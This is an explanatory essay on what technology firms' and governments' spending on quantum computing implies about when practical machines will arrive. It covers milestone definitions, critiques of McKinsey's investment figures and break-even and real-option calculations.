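# What technology firms' investment in quantum computing says about when practical machines will arrive

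## What counts as a practical quantum computer

A quantum computer calculates with the states of quantum objects, such as single atoms or small superconducting circuits, whereas an ordinary ("classical") computer uses electronic bits. Physicists have methods for solving a few kinds of problem, such as factoring large numbers and simulating materials, that they expect to run far faster on a quantum computer than on any classical one. Several technology firms have built small quantum computers and are spending heavily to build larger ones. IBM announced in June 2026 that it plans to invest more than $10 billion in quantum computing over five years (IBM, 2026).

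No quantum computer is yet useful enough to justify its cost. Eisert and Preskill (2025), in *Mind the gaps*, wrote that practically useful and economically viable quantum computations did not yet exist, and that it was unclear when they would. The industry analyst Vellante (2026), in *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry*, wrote that the impact on industry was still years away.

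How close a practical quantum computer is depends on what counts as practical. IBM alone has separate target dates for beating classical computers, making a difference to industry and correcting errors at scale. Large firms rarely put billions into something they think hopeless, so their spending is some evidence that a practical machine is close, but they also fund projects they consider unlikely to succeed.

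### Qubits, errors and error correction

A bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of both. Describing a register of *n* qubits takes 2^*n* weights, which is about a million billion numbers for 50 qubits. Measuring the register gives only a single string of 0s and 1s, not the weights, so a useful algorithm has to apply operations, called gates, that make the weights of wrong answers cancel and those of right answers build up. Physicists know how to do this for only a minority of problems. The machine must often also repeat the same sequence of gates, called a circuit, many times, collecting one sample per run.

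Operations sometimes fail. *Timelines*, a chapter of an online introduction to the field, gives the rule of thumb that a machine with one error per thousand operations can do roughly a thousand operations. If errors occur independently at that rate, a run of 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37 percent of the time, and a run of 7,500 about once in 1,800 tries. For a million operations, the chance is less than 1 in 10⁴³⁰.

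Programmers can raise the limit with error mitigation, running many versions of a circuit and using statistics to remove the effect of the noise. This helps at the scale of current machines, such as the Nighthawk r2 processor, which IBM (2026) rates at more than 7,500 operations on 120 qubits. But mitigation cannot raise the limit to millions of operations because, as Eisert and Preskill point out, the number of repetitions grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

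Error correction can, at least in theory, make a quantum computer more reliable if its components' error rate is below a threshold. Ordinary bits illustrate the principle. Suppose each bit flips with probability *p* = 1 percent, and a 0 is stored as 000, a 1 as 111, and the value is read by majority vote. The vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three bits flip, which happens with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. If *p* is 60 percent instead, three copies fail 65 percent of the time and five copies 68 percent, so adding bits makes things worse. The threshold in this example is 50 percent, the error rate below which adding bits reduces errors.

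Correcting errors is harder with qubits because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied and reading a qubit destroys its superposition. Engineers therefore spread the state of one *logical* qubit over many *physical* qubits, the hardware units, and repeatedly measure whether groups of them still agree. This reveals errors without revealing the data. The checks use faulty operations, and qubits suffer a second kind of error besides flips, so the threshold is much lower than in the toy case. It is around 1 percent for the surface code, the most studied design. If the hardware's error rate stays below the threshold and errors are only weakly correlated, designers can make the logical error rate as low as they like by adding physical qubits. A machine that corrects its errors this way while it computes is *fault-tolerant*.

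The further the hardware's error rate is below the threshold, the fewer times the code must be enlarged to reach a given logical error rate. Eisert and Preskill describe an experiment in which Google stored one logical qubit and enlarged the code twice, roughly halving the logical error rate each time. At that pace, cutting it by a further factor of a billion would take thirty more enlargements. If each enlargement cut the error rate by a factor of ten, it would take nine.

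### Four milestones

The first milestone is **quantum advantage**, when a quantum computer beats the best classical method on some task, useful or not. Usage varies, however. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), from a workshop held under the US National Quantum Initiative, reserves "advantage" for useful applications and calls superiority on a useless task "supremacy". It adds that supremacy is neither necessary nor sufficient for advantage. That seems right, since a machine can produce random strings that no supercomputer could match but that nobody may want. Another machine might be worth using only because it does a job more cheaply than classical computers can.

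IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, from July 2026, describes three demonstrations. One is a sampling task, in which the machine only has to produce strings with the right frequencies. The second tracks the magnetization of a system under repeated pulses of energy, on up to 74 qubits, and the third tracks the spread of information through a quantum material, on 56 qubits. Leading classical methods disagreed with one another on both the second and the third. Physicists may care about such answers, but it isn't obvious who would pay for them.

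IBM's three results may not hold up, either. Hagar (2026), in *The NISQ Trap*, published two weeks before them, reviewed the earlier record of noisy, uncorrected machines. For all but one of the flagship claims, someone had within eighteen months reproduced the result classically, shown that it relied on structure classical methods can handle, or proved that classical methods can simulate circuits of that type. Hagar attributes this to noise, which restricts the hardware to short or highly structured circuits, the kinds that classical algorithms compress well. IBM's results include new ways of checking the quantum answer, so they may hold up better than earlier claims. Given Hagar's record, though, it would be sensible to wait until early 2028 before calling them settled.

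**An early fault-tolerant machine** would avoid that problem by running much longer circuits. IBM's roadmap includes one called Starling, which would run 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits. The US Department of Energy wants a machine with 150 to 250 logical qubits that can run circuits with 100,000 of the operations that are hardest to protect from errors. Hagar cites two physicists on what the department's machine could do. Jay Sau of the University of Maryland could not name a scientific question that it would answer without a breakthrough in device quality. Pranav Gokhale of the quantum firm Infleqtion expected an advantage on models of magnetism and superconductivity with only 100 logical qubits.

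A fault-tolerant quantum computer may still have nothing valuable to compute. Hartmut Neven, the founder of Google's quantum laboratory, said in Physics Today's *Quantum computing ramps up in private sector* (2020) that a reliable machine would come sooner or later, and that he worried more about the "discovery risk" of finding no valuable algorithms.

A company can announce "logical qubits" without having a practical quantum computer. IBM's sampling demonstration used 70 of them, but the team discarded runs in which the checks found errors. Eisert and Preskill warn that this approach will not scale. As circuits get longer, fewer runs pass the checks.

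A practical quantum computer produces results worth more than the cost of running it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, uses nearly the same test in its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which evaluates companies' plans, and calls such a machine "utility-scale". The test is harder than it sounds because a quantum result is worth no more than it would cost to get the same result another way. If a classical cluster can compute a property of a molecule for $50,000, the quantum answer is worth at most about $50,000. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (2025) uses a similar standard, under which the quantum computer has to be faster than a classical computer of comparable cost.

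An algorithm can have a huge theoretical speedup and still fail this test. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) notes that loading data and measuring results can take more time than the faster calculation saves. Repeating the calculation also takes time. Some applications need a billion samples, which would take just under three hours at 100,000 samples per second, the top speed IBM gives for Nighthawk r2, and more than eleven days at 1,000 per second.

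A reported speedup also doesn't necessarily mean that a quantum computer is faster than a classical one. IBM says that the energy company E.ON got a 15-fold speedup on Nighthawk r2 in work on managing power grids, but the comparison is with IBM's previous quantum processor. E.ON might still have done better with a classical computer.

**A cryptographically relevant quantum computer** could break the public-key encryption and signatures now in wide use. It would run Shor's algorithm, which dates from 1994. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) stresses that this algorithm needs a large fault-tolerant machine, unlike the sampling tasks behind most claims of quantum advantage. *Timelines* cites an estimate that breaking RSA-2048, a standard form of encryption, would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. That figure assumes the error-correction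 methods of 2020, and later work has lowered it considerably. The chapter also gives estimates, on similar assumptions, of 4 to 5 million qubits for two enzyme problems of interest to chemists and just under a million for a model of a quantum magnet.

Judging by those numbers, a practical machine could arrive well before one that breaks codes. But a codebreaking machine could also come first, because Shor's algorithm has a known benefit and produces answers anyone can check, while most commercial uses still lack a convincing algorithm. In that case, the machine might be practical only for a single intelligence agency.

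### How the answer depends on the milestone

The number of operations each milestone requires gives a rough comparison between them. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) distinguishes three ranges, which provide most of the entries in the middle column below.

| Milestone | Operations, roughly | Is it close, as of December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum advantage | Thousands to a million | Probably here, if IBM's July results survive |
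| Early fault-tolerant machine | Up to 100 million for Starling | Target dates of 2028 (US Department of Energy) and 2029 (IBM) |
| Practical machine | A million to a billion for a few narrow uses; a billion to a trillion for broad ones | More likely than not by 2033, in DARPA's estimate |
| Cryptographically relevant machine | A billion to a trillion | IBM's Blue Jay, planned for 2033 or later, would only just enter this range |

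An executive and a sceptic can therefore both be right if they mean different rows of the table. When IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in June that "the quantum era is no longer ahead of us, it has started", he had a fair case if he meant the first row. Investors who took him to mean the third row believed something for which there was no evidence.

Firms also do not plan to pass the milestones strictly in order. Vellante reports that IBM now aims to demonstrate "industry impact" by 2028, a year before Starling, a goal that depends on collaboration with other researchers. IBM is therefore betting that noisy machines will have some use. If Hagar is right about them, that bet will probably fail, but Starling could still arrive on time.

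"Practical" can cover a wide range of value. *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)*, a set of slides by DARPA's Stoutimore (2025), separates scientific utility, worth over $10 million, from industrial utility, worth over $1 billion. Here, a machine is practical if its results are worth more than the cost of running it, whoever benefits. The running cost includes a fair share of the hardware but not the earlier research, so a machine can be practical even if its maker never recovers the investment. The value must come from the answers the machine computes, so money that customers pay to experiment and learn does not count. "Near-term" means by the end of 2031, about five years from now. DARPA's estimate runs two years past that, so it is compatible with less than even odds for the near term. The agency's view has also changed quickly. In September 2024, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative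 (QBI)*, by its program manager Altepeter (2024), listed success by 2033 as unlikely.

### Spending, expectation and fact

People who use investment to predict when practical quantum computers will arrive tend to conflate three claims: that a firm is spending money on quantum computing, that its managers expect a practical machine by the end of 2031, and that such a machine will exist by then.

A firm that invests in quantum computing does not necessarily expect a practical machine soon. The National Academies' *Feasibility and Time Frames of Quantum Computing* (2019) called the investment of that time "largely speculative", since the aim was to build a technology that would create a new market. Managers can approve such spending even if they think success is unlikely or a long way off.

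IBM's CEO, Krishna, expects quantum computing to show up in the company's earnings within about three years, according to *IBM CEO expects quantum computing to have measurable earnings impact by 2028-29* (Sunil, 2026). Those earnings could come before IBM has a practical machine. It has signed more than $1.1 billion in quantum contracts since 2017 without one, and it could earn more in the same way, from laboratories and companies that want to explore the technology.

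Sincere expectations can also be wrong. In 2020 Jeremy O'Brien, a co-founder of the startup PsiQuantum, told Physics Today that the firm would have a useful machine with a million logical qubits in a handful of years. It had raised about a quarter of a billion dollars by then. Six years later PsiQuantum is in the final stage of DARPA's evaluation, which examines whether its design would work if built. A firm could instead be too pessimistic, if its managers doubted that a practical machine would exist by 2031 and a competitor built one by then.

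## Adding up what technology firms spend

Nobody publishes a total for what technology firms spend on quantum computing. IBM has announced a five-year plan and startups report what they raise from investors, but Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia do not report their quantum spending separately. The published figures also measure different things. Some are budgets for the current year, others are what firms intend to spend, and at least one reported billion-dollar investment was mostly a swap of shares.

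### The large technology firms

IBM says its $10 billion will cover research and development, capital expenditure (buildings and equipment), scaling up manufacturing, partnerships, and acquisitions, but it does not say how much will go to each. It could spend $8 billion on research, or spend $3 billion on research and make one large takeover. The mix matters because IBM could resell a company it bought, or decide not to buy one, but could not recover the salaries it had paid to physicists.

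Outsiders have to guess what the other large firms spend. McKinsey's annual survey, *Quantum Technology Monitor* (2026), assumes that Alibaba, Amazon's cloud division, Google and IBM each put $100 million a year into superconducting qubits, and that Intel puts $50 million a year into another type. Microsoft, which has its own hardware programme, is not on the list. The $100 million is clearly a placeholder, since it is the same round number for four very different companies. Yet across the four companies it adds up to $1.2 billion over 2023–25, half of the $2.4 billion that McKinsey gives for all funding of superconducting machines.

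IBM's plan averages $2 billion a year, twenty times what McKinsey assumed. IBM may be raising its spending steeply, McKinsey may have guessed low, or the plan may include factories and takeovers that McKinsey left out. Probably all three are partly true. If McKinsey's guess for IBM could be this far off, its guess for Google deserves little trust.

Large firms also buy startups, or parts of them. Google bought Atlantic Quantum, a hardware startup. Nvidia had made no quantum acquisitions when McKinsey compiled its report, but its venture arm joined 2025 funding rounds for PsiQuantum and Quantinuum. Quantinuum makes trapped-ion computers and is controlled by the industrial group Honeywell. The startups announced the size of the rounds but not how much Nvidia contributed.

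### Specialist firms and their investors

Quantum startups, which by McKinsey's definition include young publicly traded companies, raised $12.6 billion in 2025, up from $2.0 billion in 2024. Private investment had reached about $2.1 billion in 2021, according to McKinsey's *Quantum investment surge*, and then stayed between $1 billion and $2 billion a year through 2024. More than 90 percent of the 2025 money went to quantum computing, and the rest went to quantum sensors and communication.

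Most of this money came from investors rather than technology firms. Of the $12.2 billion that McKinsey counts as private, 44 percent (about $5.4 billion) came from stock markets, 34 percent (about $4.1 billion) from private funds and 22 percent (about $2.7 billion) from corporations. The surge therefore mostly reflects the opinions of investors, few of whom can inspect the hardware as closely as an engineer at Google or IBM can.

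Even the $2.7 billion from corporations is too high, because it appears to include IonQ's $1,075 million takeover of Oxford Ionics, a British startup. McKinsey reports $1,087 million of corporate investment in British startups, only $12 million more than that deal. IonQ, an American maker of trapped-ion computers, paid almost entirely in its own shares, so the takeover did not provide a billion dollars for research. Excluding the takeover, corporations invested about $1.6 billion in outside quantum startups in 2025.

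The Oxford Ionics takeover also distorts McKinsey's figure for the average reverse merger, which rose from $190 million to $788 million. The higher figure is the average of only two deals in McKinsey's list, the takeover and a $500 million stock-market listing by the Canadian firm Xanadu. Yet this is the largest increase among the funding rounds whose growth McKinsey cites as a sign of investors' "stronger appetite".

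Ten deals made up about 60 percent of the year's total. IonQ raised $2.3 billion in two share sales, Quantinuum raised $839 million and PsiQuantum raised $750 million. A company can take years to spend such sums. In 2024, IonQ had revenue of about $43 million and spent about $137 million on research and development. At that rate, the money it raised in 2025 would cover about 17 years of research and development. IonQ is growing fast and will surely spend the money sooner, but not all of it on quantum computers. In 2025 it also bought Capella Space, which operates radar satellites.

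Ivezic (2026), in *McKinsey Quantum Technology Monitor 2026*, calls the $12.6 billion "directionally correct but precisely wrong". Ivezic, who runs a quantum technology consultancy, asks how McKinsey divides a funding round when a company works on both quantum computing and AI. SandboxAQ, which accounts for $450 million of the total, does both.

As a rough correction, taking 90 percent of the $12.6 billion and subtracting the takeover leaves a little over $10 billion of new money for quantum computing companies in 2025. That is still several times the 2024 figure, so investment did surge. The total excludes money raised after 2025, including Quantinuum's share offering in 2026.

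### Public money

The largest recent public programme in the United States would give money directly to firms. The U.S. Department of Commerce proposed $2.013 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises the chip industry (*Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies*, May 21, 2026). IBM would get $1 billion and the contract chipmaker GlobalFoundries $375 million, both for factories. Atom Computing, D-Wave, Infleqtion, PsiQuantum, Quantinuum and Rigetti would get up to $100 million each, and Diraq up to $38 million.

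The letters were not binding, according to Quantum Computing Report's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes $2 Billion CHIPS Investment*, but most have since become contracts. On September 8 the department signed final awards of up to $775 million with GlobalFoundries, Rigetti, D-Wave, PsiQuantum and Quantinuum (Hsiao, 2026, *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached*). Eight days later IBM (2026) announced the final $1 billion award to Anderon, its new subsidiary for making quantum chips. The other $238 million was for Atom Computing, Infleqtion and Diraq.

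Unlike ordinary grants, these awards give the government a minority stake in each company. Ivezic (2026), in *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity*, reports from securities filings that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each handed over shares worth the full $100 million at signing, while about half the cash depends on technical milestones. In effect, the three firms sold stock to the government before being fully paid for it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, called the programme illegal in *Ranking Member Lofgren Calls Out Trump Admin for Illegal Use of CHIPS* (2026), arguing that Congress had meant the money for semiconductor research.

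European figures need even more care. The Quantum Act that the European Commission proposed on November 25 sets aside no money for research or companies, according to *What the EU Quantum Act changes for quantum companies?* (Stanciuc, 2026), although a headline that day read *EU unveils €50 billion quantum industry investment plans* (Euronews, 2026). The €50 billion belongs to a separate Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, for which the proposal only "lays the groundwork" (European Commission, *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*).

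HardverFokusz.hu's *Bemutatták az uniós Quantum Act tervezetét* (2026) describes the €50 billion as an initial target, which the Commission hopes to reach with money from the European Investment Bank, member states and private investors. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Quantum Leap* (2026) describes it as money for both quantum computing and AI. It is not known how much would go to quantum computing if the fund is created.

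Stanciuc reports that European governments had announced €8.6 billion in quantum funding, compared with €5.3 billion of public funding in the United States. But American startups received more private money in 2025, about €7 billion compared with €1.1 billion for startups in the EU.

McKinsey puts announced public investment worldwide at about $55 billion. Two entries make up about two-fifths of that total. One is a $15.3 billion estimate for China, which Ivezic investigated for months before giving it up as unknowable. The other is a $7.4 billion Japanese programme that also covers ordinary chip design. McKinsey adds that the vast majority of government money goes to universities and other academic research.

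### Customers' trial budgets

Banks, drug companies and manufacturers also spend money on quantum computing, mainly to find out whether they will have a use for it. McKinsey surveyed such customers in 2025. Of the companies it analysed, 48 percent budgeted less than $5 million a year, 19 percent $5–10 million, 26 percent $10–50 million and 7 percent more than $50 million. The largest budget was $200 million.

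McKinsey's headline finding is that a third of the companies it surveyed spend at least $10 million a year on quantum computing. *Why some companies are spending millions on quantum computing* (Mercer, 2026) points out that the survey covered a selection of large companies, so the figure doesn't represent all businesses. The survey also went to people who manage quantum budgets, so it could hardly have found many firms without one.

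A rough calculation suggests that the selected companies are unusual, or that much of the money never reaches the makers of quantum computers. McKinsey counts more than 300 companies that work with quantum suppliers. If their budgets were distributed like those in the survey, with each at the bottom of its band, they would total about $2.1 billion a year. Yet McKinsey estimates that quantum computing companies had revenue of only $1.1–1.4 billion in 2025, some of it from governments. Both explanations are plausible. According to McKinsey (2026), the budgets go mostly to developing applications, connecting them to existing systems and training staff, and much less to hardware.

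### The entries side by side

The table sorts the main entries by kind. The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some money twice. IonQ's share sales, for example, are part of the startup total.

| Date | Who | Amount | Kind of spending | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | IBM | More than $10 billion over five years | Research, plant, partnerships and acquisitions, in unknown proportions | Plan |
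| 2023–25 | Google, Amazon, Alibaba | Undisclosed; McKinsey assumes $100 million a year each | Internal research, including payroll and equipment | Outsider's guess |
| 2025 | All quantum startups | $12.6 billion | Share sales, venture funding, minority stakes and one large takeover | Raised, much of it probably unspent |
| 2025 | IonQ | $2.3 billion | Share sales | Raised |
| 2025 | Quantinuum | $839 million | Venture funding, including minority stakes | Raised |
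| 2025 | IonQ, for Oxford Ionics | $1.1 billion | Acquisition, mostly in shares | Completed |
| May–September 2026 | US Commerce Department | $2.0 billion for nine firms | Public subsidy in return for shares | Up to $1.775 billion in final awards by mid-September |
| November 2026 | European Union | €50 billion target for a general technology fund | Public and private purchases of shares | Proposal |
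| 2025 | Large companies in McKinsey's survey | A third have at least $10 million a year | Customers' trial budgets | Yearly budgets |

### The sums in proportion

IBM can easily afford its plan, which averages $2 billion a year, or about 3 percent of its 2024 revenue of $62.8 billion. IBM spent about $7.5 billion on research and development that year. The plan's yearly average would equal about 27 percent of that budget if all of it went to research, and 13 percent if only half did. Either way, quantum computing has become one of IBM's main projects, but the company would survive if it failed.

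The firms building AI data centres spend very little on quantum computing by comparison. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $52.5 billion on property and equipment in 2024, mostly servers and data centres. That is about 500 times the $100 million that McKinsey assumed for Google's quantum work. Amazon spent about $83 billion, some of it on warehouses, or roughly 800 times the assumed figure. McKinsey's guess could be badly wrong, but even if Google spent as much on quantum computing as IBM plans to, Alphabet's capital spending would be 26 times that amount. Quantum startups worldwide raised less than a quarter as much in 2025 as Alphabet alone spent on property and equipment in 2024.

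These ratios show how much a firm would lose if its quantum programme failed. Google would lose very little. A company can spend a five-hundredth as much on one thing as on another without having to choose between them, so the existence of Google's programme is weak evidence that its managers are confident.

The ratios do not show that Google's managers think a practical machine is far away. Data centres cost so much because Alphabet is building many copies of something that already works, for existing customers. Nobody can yet do that with quantum computers, and a laboratory with a few hundred physicists could not usefully spend $50 billion, however optimistic its director was. A budget of $100 million a year would suit a firm whether it expected a practical machine in 2030 or in 2045.

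A change in one firm's spending is more informative than a comparison between two technologies. If IBM has increased its spending from about $100 million a year to $2 billion, its managers have probably either learned something that made the project look more worthwhile or begun a more expensive stage of it. However, IBM has not published the earlier figure.

### Mistakes in counting

People often count planned spending as money already spent. Even at a constant rate, IBM would have spent only about $1 billion of its $10 billion by now, and it can cut the rest if results disappoint. Public programmes have a similar problem, since a government may announce a sum one year, sign contracts for part of it the next and pay over several more.

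Adding up announcements can also count the same money twice. The year's headline figures total $14.8 billion: IBM's $10 billion plan, its $1 billion in cash for Anderon, the $2.013 billion in letters of intent, the $775 million in final awards and the Commerce Department's final $1 billion for Anderon. The final awards, including Anderon's, are the same money as the letters, so the sum falls to $13 billion. IBM's contribution to Anderon may also be part of its $10 billion plan, which covers manufacturing. If so, the total is $12 billion.

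A company's market value is different from the money invested in it. Suppose that a quantum company has 300 million shares and sells 10 million new ones at $50 each. The sale raises $500 million, and at that price the company's market value is $15.5 billion. If the share price then doubles, the market value rises to $31 billion, but the company receives no more money. It could raise more by selling new shares at the higher price, as several quantum firms have done, but only those sales would count as investment. McKinsey's projection that quantum technology companies will be worth $1.2–2 trillion by 2035 is an estimate of market value, not of investment or sales. McKinsey calculated it by multiplying a projected market of $60–100 billion by 20.

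"Market size" can mislead in the same way, because it suggests sales. McKinsey's figure of about $15 billion for the 2025 quantum computing market combines investment in startups, their revenue and the assumed internal spending of the large firms. Revenue makes up less than a tenth of it.

Revenue also does not necessarily reflect demand for a working machine. IBM has signed $1.1 billion of contracts since 2017, or roughly $120 million a year, about a sixteenth of what it now plans to spend. IBM says clients signed them to advance their "exploration and use of quantum computing". A bank that expected no practical machine for fifteen years might still sign such a contract to train its staff, test an algorithm or avoid falling behind a competitor.

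McKinsey's own account of the market supports this reading. It reports that customers are paying for joint research, that large-scale sales are still to come, and that customers complain of unclear uses and immature hardware. Mercer cites a March 2026 paper by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which likewise found that companies in ten countries were still exploring quantum computing.

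## Calculating what the spending implies about date and probability

Managers who commit $10 billion to quantum computing and want the money back must think they have some chance of success. Spending that much on a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $100 billion business would make no sense. The *break-even probability* is the lowest chance of success at which a spending plan is worth its cost. It depends on the size of the payoff and how long the firm must wait for it, so nobody can infer a date from a budget without further assumptions.

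### The break-even condition

Money that arrives later is worth less today because the firm could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime. At 10 percent a year, $1 grows to $2.59 in ten years. A firm that can earn 10 percent should therefore pay no more than about 39 cents now for $1 due in ten years. If it has only a one-in-five chance of getting the dollar, it should pay no more than about 8 cents. The same reasoning applies to a research programme, which is worthwhile if

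*p* × *V* / (1 + *r*)^*T* > *C*

where

- *p* is the chance that the programme succeeds
- *V* is what success would be worth to the firm on the day the machine arrives
- *T* is the number of years until then
- *r* is the discount rate, the yearly return that the firm demands on its investments
- *C* is the present value of the cost, meaning all the planned spending converted to today's money in the same way.

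The break-even probability is the value of *p* at which the two sides are equal, which is *C* × (1 + *r*)^*T* / *V*.

*V* is the value of all the profits the machine would ever bring, after the costs of building machines and selling their use, rather than one year's sales. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a business that made a steady profit of $10 billion a year forever would be worth $100 billion.

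*p* is the chance that this firm succeeds, which is lower than the chance that any firm does. Suppose managers think that at most one of three equally matched firms will make money from practical machines. If they give their own firm a 12 percent chance, they must give a 36 percent chance that one of the three will succeed.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a firm spends $2 billion at the end of each year for five years and uses a discount rate of 10 percent. The $2 billion is the yearly average of IBM's plan, but the other numbers are only illustrative. The five payments are worth $7.6 billion today, and a $100 billion prize that arrives in ten years is worth $38.6 billion today. Dividing $7.6 billion by $38.6 billion gives a break-even probability of about 20 percent.

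The table gives the result for other dates and prizes. The first row is the near-term case, five years from now, at the end of 2031.

| Machine arrives in | Prize of $50 billion | Prize of $100 billion | Prize of $300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 24% | 12% | 4% |
| 10 years | 39% | 20% | 7% |
| 15 years | 63% | 32% | 11% |
| 20 years | Not worthwhile even if certain | 51% | 17% |

Waiting 20 years instead of five makes the required chance about four times as high. Cutting the prize from $300 billion to $50 billion makes the required chance six times as high, and nobody knows the size of the prize to within a factor of six. McKinsey's projected market of $60–100 billion a year gives a rough idea of it. A firm that won a quarter of an $80 billion market and kept a quarter of its sales as profit would earn $5 billion a year, which is worth $50 billion if it continues forever. A $300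 billion prize would require $30 billion a year in profit, nearly half of IBM's 2024 revenue, unless profits grew quickly after the machine arrived.

The table understates the break-even probability for late dates, because it assumes that the firm spends nothing after the fifth year. A laboratory that expects its machine in year 15 has to pay its physicists until then. If the firm went on spending $2 billion a year until the machine arrived, the break-even probability for a $100 billion prize would still be 12 percent at five years, but would rise to 32 percent at ten years and 64 percent at fifteen. At twenty years, the plan would lose money even if success were certain.

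### The right to stop

In practice, the firm can stop before spending the full $10 billion, which the calculation so far has ignored. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of learning after two years that its approach fails, in which case it quits. The first two payments are worth $3.5 billion today. The other three are worth $4.1 billion, but the firm has only a 40 percent chance of making them. Its expected cost therefore falls from $7.6 billion to about $5.1 billion, and the break-even probability for a $100 billion prize in ten years falls from 20 percent to about 13 percent.

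The 13 percent is the chance of success as the managers see it at the start. The approach can succeed only if it survives the first two years, which has a 40 percent chance, so if it does survive, they would need to put the chance of success at about 33 percent. A firm can therefore sensibly start a programme that it expects to cancel.

Economists call this kind of early spending a *real option*, a small payment now that buys the right, but not the duty, to invest more later. The name comes from financial options, such as the right to buy a share next year at a price fixed today. The holder uses that right only if the share is then worth more than the fixed price.

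*Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) gives the example of a project whose first phase costs $1. There is an even chance that this phase completes the project, and otherwise the firm needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. The expected cost of finishing is $3, so a firm committed to finishing would expect to lose 20 cents. But a firm that can quit would do so if it needed the second phase, rather than pay $4 for something worth $2.80. It is therefore paying $1 for an even chance of $2.80, an expected gain of 40 cents.

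This project is worth starting only because its cost is uncertain. If the total cost were certain to be $3, the firm would lose 20 cents and should turn the project down. If the cost is either $1 or $5, the average is still $3, but the firm gets the full benefit of the low cost and can abandon the project before paying most of the high one. Pindyck credits an earlier model by Roberts and Weitzman with showing that the early stages of a project can be worth paying for even when the whole project, costed in advance, is not. Weitzman and two colleagues used that model to assess demonstration plants for synthetic fuel, and found that what the builders learned about costs could justify the first plants.

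Uncertainty favours starting when the firm can resolve it only by doing the work, which Pindyck calls technical uncertainty. Other costs, such as the price of materials, change whether or not the firm invests, and waiting can then be more profitable. In another of Pindyck's examples, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 now and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal probability. Investing now gains 20 cents. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, gains 60 cents on average.

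Firms can resolve some uncertainties about quantum computing only by building hardware, but they can resolve others by waiting. No one can be sure that 100,000 qubits will work together without building a machine that size. But a firm can read its competitors' papers, and if someone finds a valuable new algorithm, owners of quantum hardware will benefit whether or not they paid for the search. A firm that expects to learn mostly from others should keep a small team and wait. A large hardware budget suggests that managers think they have to learn by building, or that they would lose too much by coming second. They could think either even if a practical machine were 15 years away.

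### Beliefs that fit the same budget

A manager who expects a 20 percent chance of a $300 billion prize in 20 years should approve the $10 billion plan in the table, and so should one who expects a 30 percent chance of a $50 billion prize in five years. An outsider who sees only the budget cannot tell which forecast the manager held.

Real managers are unlikely to have a single date in mind. Suppose one thinks a $100 billion machine has a 5 percent chance of arriving in year 5, 15 percent in year 10, 20 percent in year 15 and 20 percent in year 20, with a 40 percent chance that it never arrives. The expected value, after discounting, is $16.6 billion, more than twice the cost of the five-year plan. If the firm instead spent $2 billion a year until the machine arrived, and gave up after 20 years if it hadn't, the expected cost would be about $15.5 billion, and the programme would still be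 just worthwhile. So a manager could approve a budget like IBM's while giving the machine only a 5 percent chance of arriving within five years.

The budget rules out some beliefs, and a larger budget would rule out more. Someone who thought the prize was $50 billion and the chance of success 10 percent should reject the plan at every date in the table, even with the right to stop after two years. At $100 million a year, which is McKinsey's guess for Google, every figure in the table would be a twentieth as large. For a $100 billion prize, the break-even probability would be 0.6 percent at five years and 2.6 percent at twenty. Almost anyone who didn't dismiss quantum computing outright could justify spending that much, as long as *V* already accounts for the far larger sums Google would have to spend later to build a practical machine.

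This calculation assumes that managers weigh the cost of the research against the profits from a working machine. If they also have other reasons to pay for it, their spending is consistent with an even wider range of dates and probabilities.

### Discount rates and impatient shareholders

Someone who takes the spending as a sign that practical machines are close could reply that this calculation assumes companies are more patient than they are. On this view, shareholders want results soon and managers discount the future heavily, so firms seldom fund anything 15 or 20 years away. If they are funding quantum computers, they must expect practical machines sooner than that.

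Firms seem to discount more heavily than textbooks recommend. In theory, a firm should accept any project that returns more than its cost of capital, the return its shareholders and lenders require. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, used transcripts of calls with analysts to collect the discount rates and estimated capital costs of about 3,000 firms. The discount rates were 3 percentage points higher than the cost of capital on average, and in the United States the gap grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020. Firms that raised their discount rates invested less the following year, which suggests that they use the rates they give analysts when deciding what to invest.

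Firms were already setting high hurdle rates in 1990. *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates* (Poterba and Summers, 1995) found that large American firms that year required an average return of 12.2 percent after inflation.

Some of the gap reflects overheads rather than impatience. Gormsen and Huber (2023), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, found that many firms set the rate high to cover overheads, such as the cost of running headquarters, that they leave out of project forecasts. The gap was much smaller at firms that included these costs in their forecasts. *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026), a survey summary from AFP, an association of finance professionals, reports that most organisations still start from their calculated cost of capital, while others add a margin for risk.

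Adding a margin to the break-even calculation for the risk that the physics doesn't work would count that risk twice, because *p* already allows for it. Pindyck also notes that this risk has little to do with the state of the economy, so investors can largely remove it by holding many different shares. They therefore have little reason to demand a higher return for it.

If a firm with a 10 percent cost of capital nonetheless adds five points, the break-even probabilities for a $100 billion prize become 13 percent at five years, 27 percent at ten and 55 percent at fifteen. A machine 20 years away is not worth the money at any probability. The reply is therefore partly right, because a firm with a high discount rate needs an enormous prize to justify spending billions on a machine for the 2040s. But the difference between 13 and 27 percent is too small to show that managers expect a machine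 in 2031 rather than 2036.

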